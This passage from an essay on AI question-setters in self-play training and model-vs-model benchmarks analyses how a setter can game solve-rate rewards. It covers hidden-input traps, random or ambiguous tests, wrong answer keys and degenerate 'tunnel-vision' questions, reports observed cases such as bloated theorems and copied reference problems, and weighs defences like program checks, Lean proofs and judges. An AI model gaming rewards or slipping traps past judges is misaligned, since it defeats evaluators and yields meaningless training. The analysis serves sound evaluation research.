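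Sometimes the question is fine but the answer key is wrong, as when Kimi K2.5 recorded 199 subsets instead of 98. Checking keys with a program helps only if the program is correct. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025), a setter rewrote a short program and supplied an input on which the two versions gave different outputs. The solver then had to find such an input. The checking software ran both versions, but at first it tested whether the outputs were the same object in memory, not whether they had the same value. It therefore approved some program pairs based on inputs that gave equal outputs.

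Their game, which they used for training, also allows a trap in which the question and its key are both correct, so a judge that checks them would find no fault. Some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. SHA-3-256, for example, is a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit number almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a long random text from its number. A setter could write a program that behaves exactly like the original unless the SHA-3-256 value of its input matches a stored number. The setter can prove that the programs differ by revealing the secret input, which the solver has no realistic chance of finding.

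Miceli Barone and colleagues took some precautions against this. They drew the original programs from an existing dataset so that the setter couldn't obscure them, and they varied the time limit. With a fixed limit, the setter could have written a copy that waited just past the limit before giving the original's answer, and the delay would have counted as a difference. After seven rounds of training the setter, an untrained solver still found a valid input for 76% of the setter's program pairs, so the setter evidently hadn't learned to hide inputs behind such a function.

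### When a trick question is fair

Some good questions mislead people. A trick is fair if a careful reading settles the answer and if missing the trick shows a weakness in the ability the test measures. The committee question in the first section meets both conditions when it includes the rule about married couples. The tank with the 15-litre leak would also be fair if the key were "never" and the instructions allowed that answer. One way to check a question is to ask whether a competent solver that got it wrong would have to concede after seeing the key and its explanation. A solver that forgot the married couples would, but one that answered 67 to the "1%" question could go on defending its answer.

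Whether an obstacle is irrelevant depends on what the test is for. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from pairs of similar programming problems, one much harder than the other. For instance, colouring a network so that no two linked points match is easy with two colours, but no fast general method is known for three. The setter rewrote each problem until a panel of four coding models failed it. It could make a hard problem look as if it had a shortcut, or add true conditions that didn't change the answer.

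The finished statements average 378 words, and the rewriting lowered accuracy by 29.6 percentage points on the easy problems and 19.5 on the hard ones. Much of that text would be an irrelevant obstacle in an ordinary programming test, but it's defensible here because the benchmark is meant to test whether models choose a method from a problem's structure or from familiar wording.

Sayeedi and colleagues had the setter maximise the number of panel models that fail, but only among rewrites that pass a set of fairness checks. A program runs a reference solution on every example in the rewrite and looks for missing input limits and missing tie-breaking rules. A model from outside the panel must also solve the rewritten problem. Another model scores clarity and faithfulness, but a high score can't make up for a failed check.

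Three student annotators still judged 20 of 480 sampled rewrites (4.2%) unfaithful to the original problem. The researchers removed those 20. If the unsampled ones have the same error rate, about 70 of the benchmark's 2,114 statements are still faulty.

### How a setter can game the solve rate

An obvious repair is to stop paying for questions that nobody solves. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, work out what a very capable setter would do next. In this training study, one model alternates between planting bugs in real software projects and repairing them. The setter loses 1 point if the bug fails the validity checks. If the solver's attempts all fail or all succeed, the setter loses $\alpha$ points, where $\alpha = 0.8$. At any solve rate in between, it earns

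$$r = 1 - s - \alpha s.$$

Wei and colleagues adapted this rule from Absolute Zero, a system in which a model sets itself coding tasks. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), Absolute Zero gives a reward of $1 - s$ for setting a task only when some but not all attempts solve it.

With eight attempts at each bug, one success earns the setter 0.775 and no success costs it 0.8. The best bug is therefore hard, but not so hard that all eight attempts are likely to fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the formula for partly solved bugs is already correct when all eight succeed, because it gives $-\alpha$ there as well. Only the case of eight failures needs a correction, so the expected reward for a valid bug is

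$$R(p) = 1 - (1+\alpha)\left[p + (1-p)^8\right].$$

The expected reward is highest when $8(1-p)^7 = 1$, which gives $p \approx 0.26$. Wei and colleagues put the target at around 0.2, but the difference hardly matters because the expected reward is 0.34 at 0.2 and 0.37 at the peak. The target depends on the number of attempts but not on the size of the penalty $\alpha$. With 64 attempts, the best solve rate would be about 6%, because the setter could make bugs much harder before it risked having every attempt fail.

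A target like this works only if the solve rate depends on the solver's ability, and a setter can make it depend on luck instead. If the setter writes the tests that judge a repair, it can include one that passes at random with probability $p$. Banning random tests wouldn't prevent this, because a test could compute its verdict from the text of the submitted code. The same repair would then always get the same result, but chance would still decide which repairs passed. If the builders control the tests, the setter can put the random failure in the software itself and scramble the code until no solver can find it. In each case the setter gets the highest possible reward and the solver learns nothing.

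An ambiguous question can also produce an intermediate solve rate, without any code. Suppose a quarter of solvers' attempts take "loses 1% a minute" to mean 1% of capacity, and the rest take it to mean 1% of the current contents. If the answer key is 80, which is the answer under the capacity reading, the solve rate is 25%, almost exactly the target. An intermediate solve rate is therefore weak evidence that a question is sound.

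Wei and colleagues also describe a "tunnel-vision" setter, which finds one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust and writes nothing else. It might set longer and longer multiplications, or chain together several tasks of medium difficulty, all of which the solver must get right. By the previous section's formula for compounding errors, a solver with 95% accuracy per step completes a 26-step chain about 26% of the time. If its accuracy improves to 99%, the setter can extend the chain to 134 steps and earn the same reward as before. These questions may all be sound, but a test full of them measures little besides endurance. The attacking model that put "invisible" into 78% of its questions had similarly narrowed its range, though its reward had no target solve rate.

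This analysis describes what an ideal setter could do. In practice, Wei and colleagues found that their setter made little use of the solve rate. When they made the reward depend only on the validity checks, the solver improved almost as much. They suspect that a single noisy number from eight attempts gives the setter too little information about what makes a bug hard. They advise basing the tasks on large and varied real-world material and stopping well before the setter discovers its best strategy.

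### Other reward formulas and the traps they miss

Several other training studies reward questions of moderate difficulty. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the solver passes some but not all of the tests. R-Zero, which has no answer keys, treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Its reward is highest when exactly half of the attempts give that answer. One formula with this peak is $1 - 2\lvert m - \tfrac{1}{2} \rvert$, where $m$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer.

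Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, base the reward on the variance of the results, which is $s(1-s)$ when each attempt counts as 0 or 1:

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(s(1-s) - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

This also peaks at a solve rate of one half. The table gives the reward for three solve rates, assuming that the correct answer is the most common one when solvers reach it at least half the time.

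| Reward rule | Never solved | Solved half the time | Solved 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the solve rate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The same, but no reward at the extremes | 0 or less | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Penalty of 0.8 at the extremes | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Peak at one half | Depends on agreement | 1 | 0.6 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 1 | 0.92 |

When there is an answer key, all of these rules except the plain one discourage questions that nobody solves, including those with hidden inputs or any other defect that defeats every attempt. None of them discourages an ambiguous question that divides solvers evenly, and the last three give it the maximum reward. They also fail to discourage wrong keys if solvers sometimes repeat the setter's mistake. Under the rule with a penalty of 0.8, a question with a wrong key earns 0.775 if one attempt in eight matches the key,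 which is more than almost any sound question earns.

Dropping the setter's answer key in favor of a majority vote doesn't solve this, because the majority can be wrong. *Self-Questioning Language Models* uses a majority vote for some problems, pointing out that there is no inherent reason to trust the setter's answer over the solver's. Liu and colleagues report that in R-Zero, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% during training.

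Liu and colleagues compared four of these rewards by training the same small model with each and averaging its scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests. The variance reward gave 44.9%, R-Zero's 43.6%, the threshold 41.4% and Absolute Zero's 40.7%. They describe Absolute Zero's reward simply as one minus the solve rate, so the 40.7% may come from a version that still rewarded impossible questions. They report no margins of error, and the top two scores differ by only 1.3 points. Still, the results suggest that solvers learn more from questions they get right about half the time. The study didn't count traps, so it can't show which reward produces the fewest.

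Their setter also takes each question and answer from a document that the solver doesn't see. This should reduce wrong answer keys, but it makes missing information more likely, because a question can depend on a detail found only in the document. *Search Self-play* (2025), another training study, requires the solver to be able to answer each question when given the documents the setter retrieved. If the solver fails even then, the question is probably defective.

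### Adding a score for quality

A wrong answer key is impossible in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a training study on mathematical proofs. The setter wrote theorems in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and the solver succeeded only if Lean's checker accepted its proof. The setter earned nothing for a theorem that no attempt proved or that was among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise it earned $1 - s$.

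Over a long run the theorems still degenerated. More than 80% ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. These statements had valid proofs, which the solver sometimes found, so the solve rate did not reveal the problem. Without this result, concern about the tunnel-vision setter would be mostly theoretical.

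The remedy was to multiply the solve-rate reward by a score between 0 and 1 from a third model, the guide, which rated how closely each theorem was related to an unsolved target and how clearly it was written. A hard theorem with a quality score of zero therefore got no reward. With the guide, conclusions stayed about as long as those of the original theorems, and about the same share contained "or". The solver benefited less. Bailey and colleagues estimate that it would eventually prove 67.1% of the target theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points.

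A guide of this kind would stop bloated questions and probably many with pointless conditions. It could easily miss "loses 1% a minute", which is short and natural. Bailey and colleagues also wrote its instructions by reading the output of a long trial run and telling it to penalize the flaws they saw. It should catch those flaws, but a setter may find others.

*CompassPlay* shows how a new reward can create a new shortcut. It rewards the setter for a problem when learning from it would change the solver's weights in the same direction as learning from a reference problem. In its theorem-proving experiment, the setter could see the reference problem. By the 75th round, 96% of the problems eligible for the reward were near-copies of it, many with only the names changed. Under a plain solve-rate reward, fewer than 1% were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the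 copying.

### Paying for a difference between two solvers

All the formulas so far ask how often one solver succeeds. PAIRED, a 2020 method for generating training environments, uses two. The setter's reward is its ally's score minus the opponent's, a difference called regret. For exam questions, this would be

$$r = s_{\text{ally}} - s_{\text{opponent}}.$$

The setter tries to make this gap as large as possible and the opponent learns to close it, so the method is called minimax regret. The setter gets no reward for an impossible question because both solvers fail. An ambiguous question also gives an average reward of zero if both solvers choose between the readings in the same proportions. But the setter can still be rewarded for one if the two models tend to read it differently, for instance if the ally usually thinks the question is about capacity and the opponent thinks it is about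 contents. A wrong answer key is rewarded if the ally tends to make the same mistake as the setter and the opponent doesn't.

*Ask-E* uses a similar idea to measure how well models write questions. The setter asks two solvers four trial questions and receives a summary of each answer. It then writes a final question, and succeeds if either solver, but not both, answers it correctly. Two solvers are needed because the setter could always defeat a single one with an impossible question, and recognising that a question is too hard takes little skill.

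In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions for a small model from Mistral and a larger one from Qwen. Both correctly answered its questions about remainders, number sequences and dice. But when it asked how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C never contain "AB", the larger model gave the correct answer, 2,584, and the smaller one gave 1,393. For its final question, Gemini asked the same about six-letter strings of A, B, C and D. The larger model correctly answered 2,911, and the smaller one answered 2,397.

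Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of five setters, but it succeeded in only 44.9% of its 1,900 sessions. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 37.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest, in 25.2%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to write questions without trying any on the solvers first, its success rate fell to 16.3%, and both solvers got most of the questions right. Writing a question that separates two models seems to depend heavily on evidence about those models.

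The answer key comes from a third solver, which answers the final question three times. If its answers differ, the session fails. This makes it harder for a setter to succeed by chance. If a setter asked the models to flip a coin, and each answer were equally likely to be heads or tails, the three key answers would agree a quarter of the time. Exactly one of the two solvers would then match them half the time, so the setter would succeed 12.5% of the time, less often than any of the five setters did.

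Ambiguity is more dangerous. If the third solver always takes "1% a minute" to mean 1% of the contents, its three answers agree. If each of the other two solvers chooses that reading half the time, exactly one of them will match in half of the sessions. A setter that could reliably write such questions would score 50% and beat the best result so far. PAIRED's formula would give this setter an average reward of zero, because it subtracts whenever the wrong solver succeeds, whereas *Ask-E* rewards a difference in either direction.

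There is some evidence that this isn't happening much. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weaker solver of the pair was the one that answered correctly in 8.8% of successful sessions. The paper defines the weaker solver as the one with fewer correct answers in the same ten sessions, which keeps this share low, but coin flips would still give a share of around 30% for a pair with four or five successes. Most of the successful questions therefore seem to reflect a real difference in ability.

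*Ask-E* also uses the idea for training. The setter's reward is 1 if exactly one solver is right, 0.2 if both are right and −0.2 if neither is. *Ask-E* reports that rewarding easy questions more than hard ones helped, possibly because both solvers tend to fail on unclear questions. This scheme is nearly the reverse of setting the reward to one minus the solve rate.

### Charging for rejected questions

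Tournaments usually rely on a judge and a penalty. In *LivingArena*, each match has ten rounds. All three judges must accept the setter's question before the solver sees it, and the setter loses 1 point if any judge rejects it. The solver gains 1 point for answering correctly, and the setter gains 1 if the solver answers incorrectly.

In the first eight rounds, a setter's third hit in the same subject area earns 0.5, and each later one earns 0.2. But the first two hits in each of the six areas earn full credit, so a setter can avoid the reduction entirely by switching areas.

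Suppose a trap always defeats the solver and gets past the judges with probability $a$. Its average reward is

$$a \times 1 + (1 - a) \times (-1) = 2a - 1.$$

GPT-5.5, the best setter in the tournament, averaged 0.132 points per question, so it would score higher by writing traps if more than 57% of them passed the judges. Claude Opus 4.6, the worst setter, averaged −0.256, so it would score higher with traps if more than 37% passed. The penalty therefore protects least against setters that are already bad at writing sound questions.

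Whether 57% is a high bar depends on how much the judges' errors overlap. If their errors are independent, each would have to miss 83% of traps for all three to miss 57%, since $0.83^3 \approx 0.57$. If they all miss the same traps, each needs to miss only 57%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors are possible.

These thresholds concern the setter's own score. The overall ranking is easier to exploit because it depends on which model has more points after each has questioned the other. The solver gains a point when it answers correctly, and the setter loses a point when the judges reject its question. In both cases the other model's score stays the same. The setter ends up one point worse off relative to the solver either way, so a rejection hurts its ranking no more than a correct answer does.

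A trap is then a better choice than an ordinary question if its chance of passing the judges is higher than the ordinary question's chance of scoring a hit. That threshold falls from 57% to 23.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 37% to 4.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, which are the shares of their questions that scored hits. Giving the solver a point for each rejected question would raise GPT-5.5's threshold to about 46%.

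The setters don't seem to have exploited this. In their review of rejected questions, Chen and colleagues mostly describe ordinary mistakes, such as calculations that contradicted the recorded answer. They also ran a tournament with the same scoring rule but without the running score or the instructions to attack weaknesses. The rejection rate was 25.1%, compared with 24.4% under the full instructions, and the hit rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.4%. If the full instructions had led to more traps, at least one of these rates should have been higher under them. But these models were not trained on the scoring rule, and a developer who wanted to win the tournament could train one on it.

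A larger penalty would make traps less attractive. If a rejection costs $c$ points, and a setter's ordinary questions produce hits at rate $h$ and rejections at rate $q$, a trap improves the setter's own score only when

$$a > \frac{h + c(1 - q)}{1 + c}.$$

For GPT-5.5, whose rejection rate was 9.7%, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 would raise the threshold from 57% to 79%. With a very large penalty, the threshold would approach 90%, the rate at which GPT-5.5's ordinary questions pass. But if GPT-5.5 kept writing the same questions, a penalty of 5 would lower its average score from 0.132 to about −0.25. A setter is more likely to make mistakes when writing hard questions, so it could improve that score by writing simpler ones.

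## Checking that a question is sound and its answer right

A penalty for rejected questions deters traps only if the judge recognises them, which means establishing that each question has exactly one answer and that the answer key gives it. A program can verify the key with near certainty but may not show whether the question makes sense. A model can assess both points by reading the question, but its opinion doesn't prove either.

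### Running a program or checking a proof

A short program would have caught Kimi K2.5's wrong key of 199 for the question about subsets of the numbers 1 to 12. Twelve numbers have only 4,096 subsets, so the program can go through them all and count the 98 that meet the condition. This avoids any error in applying the idea of arranging the numbers in a circle. A program can check the question about the twelve-sided polygon just as easily, by listing all 531,441 ways to colour the corners, keeping those that meet the conditions and grouping the ones that match after a rotation or reflection. It will find 27 groups without using any theorem about tours.

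These checks are strong because the program uses a different method from the setter's. NanoFlux's judge repeats the setter's steps in code, so it loses much of that advantage.

When there are too many cases to list, a formal proof can establish the answer instead. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so it can't accept a proof of a false statement unless the checker has a bug. No other kind of answer key is as reliable. But most benchmark questions are in English, so someone has to translate them into Lean, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the translation is accurate.

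Suppose a setter asks how many whole numbers $n$, counting from 0, satisfy $n - 5 = 0$. The answer is 1, since only 5 works. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $3 - 5$ is 0, and the obvious Lean translation of the equation holds for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The setter can therefore give a valid proof that the answer is 6, even though 6 is the wrong answer to the original question.

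False premises are harder to notice. For the tank whose 15-litre leak keeps it from ever filling, a careless setter recorded an answer of 140 minutes. "If the tank is full after $t$ minutes, then $t = 140$" is a true theorem, because the tank is never full and so there can be no exception. It would be just as true with 7 in place of 140. A better rule is to make the setter prove that the tank is full after $t$ minutes if and only if $t$ equals the key. Nobody can prove that about a tank that never fills, or about a question with two answers, so the proof checks both that the key is right and that there is exactly one answer. Only the translation still needs checking.

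In their training study, Bailey and colleagues avoided translation by using the Lean theorem itself as the question. A benchmark could do the same, but it would then partly measure how well solvers write Lean.

In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a training study on questions about videos, a program verifies the events in each video and the setter chooses a verified fact to ask about, which fixes the right answer. But the setter writes the wording and the wrong options freely, so a question can still be ambiguous or invalid, or give away its answer.

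### Giving the setter a source that the solver lacks

In many subjects, an answer can't be checked by running code. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) gave its setter, GPT-4, information that the solvers didn't have. For history, economics and science, GPT-4 wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it wrote a Python program with each question, and the program's output became the answer key. For questions in other languages, it wrote in English and a translation system translated the result.

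Answer keys should be more accurate when the setter works from a source instead of from memory. The questions can also be harder, because a setter with an article in front of it can ask about things it wouldn't otherwise have known. This is a response to Patel and colleagues, who objected that a model can't write a problem it couldn't solve.

AutoBencher searches for hard topics rather than hard individual questions. In each of eight rounds, the setter gets a solver's results on earlier topics, proposes five new ones and writes 50 questions on each. A program then scores the topics by how hard they are, how much the models' scores on them differ and how much they change the usual ranking. The setter writes a larger set of questions on the highest-scoring topic. The best model missed 44% of the resulting history questions, compared with about 10% of the history questions in MMLU, an older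 test written by people.

The final questions are new, so a trial question with a wrong answer key doesn't enter the benchmark just because the solver's answer didn't match the key. But a topic on which the setter often records wrong keys will still look hard.

Crowd workers who checked the questions found errors in 5% of them: 3% in mathematics and economics, 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science. A program had computed every mathematics answer key, so if the workers were right, the errors in that subject must come mostly from questions that were unclear or that didn't match their programs.

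Randomly drawn samples printed by Li, Kaiyom and colleagues show that a good source doesn't guarantee a clear question or an answer that fits it. One question reads, "What is the 13C / 12C ratio of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal?", and its answer key is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". The figure may well be right, but the question is garbled. Another asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct shelled sea animals, during the Permian–Triassic extinction, and the key says they suffered a selective extinction 10 million years before the main event. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the question, and a solver that described their fate during the extinction itself could be marked wrong.

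(There is also a mathematics set on the probability of two *dependent* events, which includes a question about rolling a die and then flipping a coin. The key, 0.08333, is correct, but those events are independent. The question is sound and tests the wrong thing.)

One check is to show other models the source and see whether they reach the labelled answer. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) does this for a benchmark of judgement in long tasks, in which each question offers two candidate answers. Four judge models read the full record of the task, and the question is kept only if all four choose the labelled answer. An earlier filter removes any question that all four answer correctly from the two candidates alone.

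The setter began with 4,657 candidate questions and rejected most of them, which left 1,809. The filter for questions that were too easy reduced these to 729, and 502 reached the final benchmark. Almost a third of the questions that met the setter's standards and passed the first filter therefore dropped out later.

If the record doesn't settle a question and the four judges guess independently, they will all choose the labelled answer one time in 16. Judges that share a preference will all choose it more often. The filter for easy questions also helps here by removing cases in which that shared preference favours the labelled answer before the judges have seen any evidence.

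### Making the setter solve its own question

Khan, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSumEval*, check the setter against itself. Their collection of games between models includes MathQuiz, which works like this:

1. A program draws a random whole number from 1 to 1,000.
2. The setter receives the number and writes a question to which it is the answer.
3. The program removes the number from the setter's context and asks the setter to solve its own question.
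4. If the setter gets the number right, the solver receives the question. If not, the setter loses the game.

In one game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the smallest prime above 400 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 7. The answer was 439.

Numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 7 occur every 42 steps, at 19, 61, 103 and so on. The last one below 400 is 397, so the first above 400 is 439, which is $6 \times 73 + 1$ and $7 \times 62 + 5$. It is prime, because no prime up to 19 divides it and the square of the next prime, 23, is 529. The answer key is therefore right, and there is no other answer. The word "prime" is unnecessary in the question, since 439 is the first number above 400 with the right remainders. Llama 3.1 405B failed the question after several attempts.

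A companion paper, also called *ZeroSumEval* (Alyahya, Khan and colleagues, 2025), gives the general form. The target can be anything a program can recognise, such as a secret string in a security puzzle, as long as the setter can't see it during the second attempt.

This check shows that the setter can solve the question without already knowing the key. It would have stopped the trap in the previous section that hides an input behind SHA-3-256, because once the program withheld the secret input, the setter would have no more chance of recovering it than the solver.

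Khan and colleagues put the chance of passing by a random guess at one in a thousand, but that holds only if the question rules out none of the thousand possible answers. A setter that asked for "a prime between 430 and 440" would leave three possibilities (431, 433 and 439) and could pass a third of the time by guessing, even though the question has no single answer.

A setter can also misread its question the same way twice. Suppose the target is 80 and the setter writes in the tank question that the leaking tank "loses 1% a minute". If it always takes this to mean 1% of capacity, it will answer 80 on the second attempt and the question will pass. The two attempts are far from independent because the same model makes both. A model trained on the game's outcome might even learn to favour wording that it reads differently from other models.

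Khan and colleagues had 13 models play each other in more than 7,000 games of seven kinds. The best of the models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In MathQuiz, solvers answered wrongly in fewer than 10% of games. Setters could rarely write a question that they could solve twice and another model couldn't solve at all. In PyJail, the setter builds a restricted Python environment with a hidden way out. Setters escaped from their own environments less than 2% of the time.

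Some of the 98% of environments that failed the check may have had a way out that the setter built but couldn't find again without its notes. The check can't distinguish these from environments with no way out, so it rejects sound questions that are easier to write than to solve. These include many of the questions a setter can write only because it has a source, which are the kind AutoBencher is designed to produce.

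### Two ways to use model judges

If the setter's second attempt isn't independent enough, the obvious step is to ask another model. MathDuels and LivingArena both do this, but at different times, and they ask the other model for different things.

| | MathDuels | LivingArena |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-5.4, which also competes | Three models that don't compete |
| Questions checked | Those that at least one solver missed | All |
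| Timing | After the solvers answer | Before the solver sees the question |
| Evidence | The key and the solvers' answers, with their reasoning | The key and the setter's own verification |
| Response to a wrong key | Replaces the key | Rejects the question |
| Questions removed | 11 of 570 | 16.4% for the average setter |

The 11 exclusions in MathDuels are 1.9% of all the problems, but the verifier didn't look at all of them. Every solver got 39% of the valid problems right, or about 218, which leaves about 352 for the verifier. It therefore excluded roughly 3% of the problems it checked. (The true share may be slightly lower, because some problems may have joined the solved-by-everyone group only after the verifier corrected their keys.)

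LivingArena rejects questions for more reasons than MathDuels does, so its setters do not necessarily write bad questions five times as often. MathDuels kept Kimi's question about subsets and corrected the answer to 98, whereas LivingArena's judges would have to reject it. They would also have to reject a question with a correct key if the setter's argument for the key contained a flaw. In some of the rejected questions that Chen and colleagues describe, the setter finds a problem while verifying its answer and corrects the verification but not the question.

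LivingArena also makes rejection easy, because all three judges must accept a question and are told to reject it when in doubt. If each judge wrongly rejected 5% of sound questions, and their errors were independent, the panel would reject 14% of sound questions. Most of the 16.4% of questions rejected could therefore be sound. The judges could equally be rejecting few sound questions and missing many bad ones. The rejection rate alone is not enough to tell which is true.

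The two benchmarks also differ in their subjects and in the models that write the questions. MathDuels accepts only mathematical problems whose answer is a single expression, while LivingArena covers six areas. In LivingArena tournaments limited to one area, the judges rejected 14.4% of questions in the humanities and social sciences and 39.6% in logic. In the main tournament, the rejection rate ranged from 8.1% for questions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 30.0% for those written by Claude Opus 4.6. Estimating how many questions were bad from any of these rates would require a systematic expert audit, which Chen and colleagues have not carried out.

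A judge has better evidence if it checks a question after the solvers have answered. When 16 models answer 98 and the key is 199, it has good reason to look again. LivingArena's judges check before the solver answers, so they lack this evidence, and when they later grade the solver's answer, their instructions describe the key as already confirmed. If they approve a wrong key, a solver that gives the right answer will probably lose the point, and no later step rechecks the key.

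MathDuels misses an error in the answer key if every solver repeats it, because the verifier runs only when answers disagree. This does little harm to the ranking, since every solver gets credit. If only the setter is right, the verifier is shown a large majority against the key and may accept the majority's answer. The verifier, GPT-5.4, is also a contestant and has the highest rating as a solver, so it judges some disputes to which it is a party.

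Xu and colleagues tested whether the choice of verifier mattered by having Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat GPT-5.4's checks on 414 problems. The two models made the same decision to keep or exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. They disagreed on about 10 problems, roughly as many as were excluded in the whole tournament. If GPT-5.4 excluded between 8 and 11 of the 414 problems, a verifier that never excluded anything would have agreed with it between 97.3% and 98.1% of the time. When almost all problems are sound, high agreement is very weak evidence that the models can find the flawed ones.

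The two verifiers chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems they both kept. Xu and colleagues checked the two disagreements by hand and found that each model had been wrong once. Each corrected its mistake after two more attempts and a majority vote. But checking only the disagreements can't reveal errors that both models make. If both take "loses 1% a minute" to mean 1% of the contents, they will agree that the tank question is sound, and nobody will review it.

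### How models come to share mistakes

Two training studies have measured what happens when a training loop uses agreement between models as evidence that an answer is correct. In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues started from R-Zero, which uses the solver's most common answer as the answer key. They sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each was valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

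R-Zero then filters the questions by consistency. It keeps those where the solver's most common answer makes up 30% to 80% of its attempts, so that the training questions are neither too easy nor too hard. This filter made the problem worse, and in the fifth round only 27.64% of the questions that passed it were valid.

If these percentages refer to the same 200 questions, they fit only one set of counts: the filter kept 123 questions, of which 34 were valid. It therefore kept 89 of the 121 invalid questions (74%) but only 34 of the 79 valid ones (43%). This is expected from the earlier argument about ambiguity. A solver tends to give scattered answers to a defective question and consistent answers to an easy, sound one, and the filter discards questions whose answers are consistent.

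GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the validity labels, so the exact shares are uncertain. The decline is real if the model applied the same standard throughout. If it became more likely to mark sound questions as invalid as they grew stranger, the labels exaggerate the decline.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, looked directly for cases where the setter and solver agree on a wrong answer. In the loop they studied, the setter writes questions and answer keys from documents, the solver trains on them, and the setter is rewarded according to the solver's results on new questions. Suppose a document gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, but the setter writes 1923 in the key. The solver learns 1923 and repeats it when a later question draws on the same document. If the setter makes the same mistake again, the two agree, and the loop counts the wrong answer as correct.

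Training ran for three rounds on models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra then checked the setter's saved answer keys and the solver's answers against the documents. In the first round, setter and solver gave the same wrong answer in 0.4% of cases for the smaller model and 0.3% for the larger. By the third round, these shares had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%. Since the two agreed in 71% and 75% of cases overall, about one agreement in twelve was on a wrong answer for the smaller model, and more than one in nine for the larger.

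Asking the same model to check more carefully helped only a little. The model answered each question three times with the document and three times without it, and the loop accepted the question only if the majority answer was the same in both cases. False agreement fell to 5.7% and 7.2%.

Their other method, CrossFit, divides the documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. Each extra solver scores the setter's questions on the group it didn't train on, so it can't have learned the setter's mistakes about those documents. False agreement fell to 3.0% and 3.7%.

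To find out why, Chen, Li and colleagues replayed the same 3,000 questions and keys with differently trained solvers:

| Solver that scores the questions | False agreement, smaller model | False agreement, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The original solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| A separate solver trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| A solver trained on a random half of the questions | 5.0% | 6.2% |
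| A solver trained on other documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Adding a second model did not help when it had been trained on the same material. Splitting the questions at random helped only a little, because questions from the same document still ended up on both sides of the split.

A benchmark builder can apply this by choosing judges that haven't trained on the setter's output or on the documents behind the questions. However, Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge that models can still share errors from their original training or from overlapping web pages, which dividing the documents won't remove. They also point out that false agreement can fall because a method rejects difficult questions. The auditor was also a model, so it could have missed some errors, although it had the documents to check against.

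A judge can spot some warning signs without knowing the answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for training questions that compares a strong model with a weak one. When the weak model does better, the answer key is often plausible but wrong, because the weak model makes the same error as the question's writer and the strong model doesn't. The filter keeps a question if the strong model's solve rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's.

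It also keeps every question that the weak model never solves, including those with an answer key so wrong that neither model ever matches it.

Another filter in the *Beam Model Technical Report* could close part of that gap. A model compares the key with a common alternative answer. If it picks the alternative, the key is probably wrong. If neither answer satisfies the question, the question may contradict itself, and if both do, the question leaves something out. For the "1% a minute" question, the key might be 80 and the common alternative 67. A good judge would find that both fit, but might miss this if given only the 80.

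### Letting the solver object

The solver has usually worked harder on the question than anyone else, so it is well placed to notice a defect. In LivingArena it can't report one, because its instructions forbid it to express doubt and a refusal to answer counts as wrong. MathDuels lets the solver object indirectly, since any answer that differs from the key sends the problem to the verifier.

R-Quest, the system that Li, Huang and colleagues built to repair R-Zero, lets the solver object to a question by answering "INVALID". During initial training, the solver earns 1 point for a correct answer or a justified objection, loses 0.5 for objecting to a sound question, and usually gets nothing for a wrong answer.

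The penalty matters because a solver that is stuck has a reason to blame the question. Let $v$ be the probability that the question is flawed and $c$ the solver's chance of answering correctly if it is sound. An objection earns $v - 0.5(1 - v)$ on average and an answer earns $c(1 - v)$, so the solver should object when

$$v > \frac{c + 0.5}{c + 1.5}.$$

If a solver is certain it has the right answer, assuming the question is sound, it should object only when the chance of a flaw is above 60%, but if it has no idea how to answer, it should object once that chance passes one third. Some mistaken objections are therefore a rational response to the rule. A larger penalty would reduce them, but solvers would also miss more flaws.

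After ten rounds, the R-Quest solver objected to 86.4% of the invalid questions in a test set of 297. R-Zero's solver never objected to more than 26.1%. But R-Quest's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was only 72.9%, so it must also have objected to 40.5% of the valid questions.

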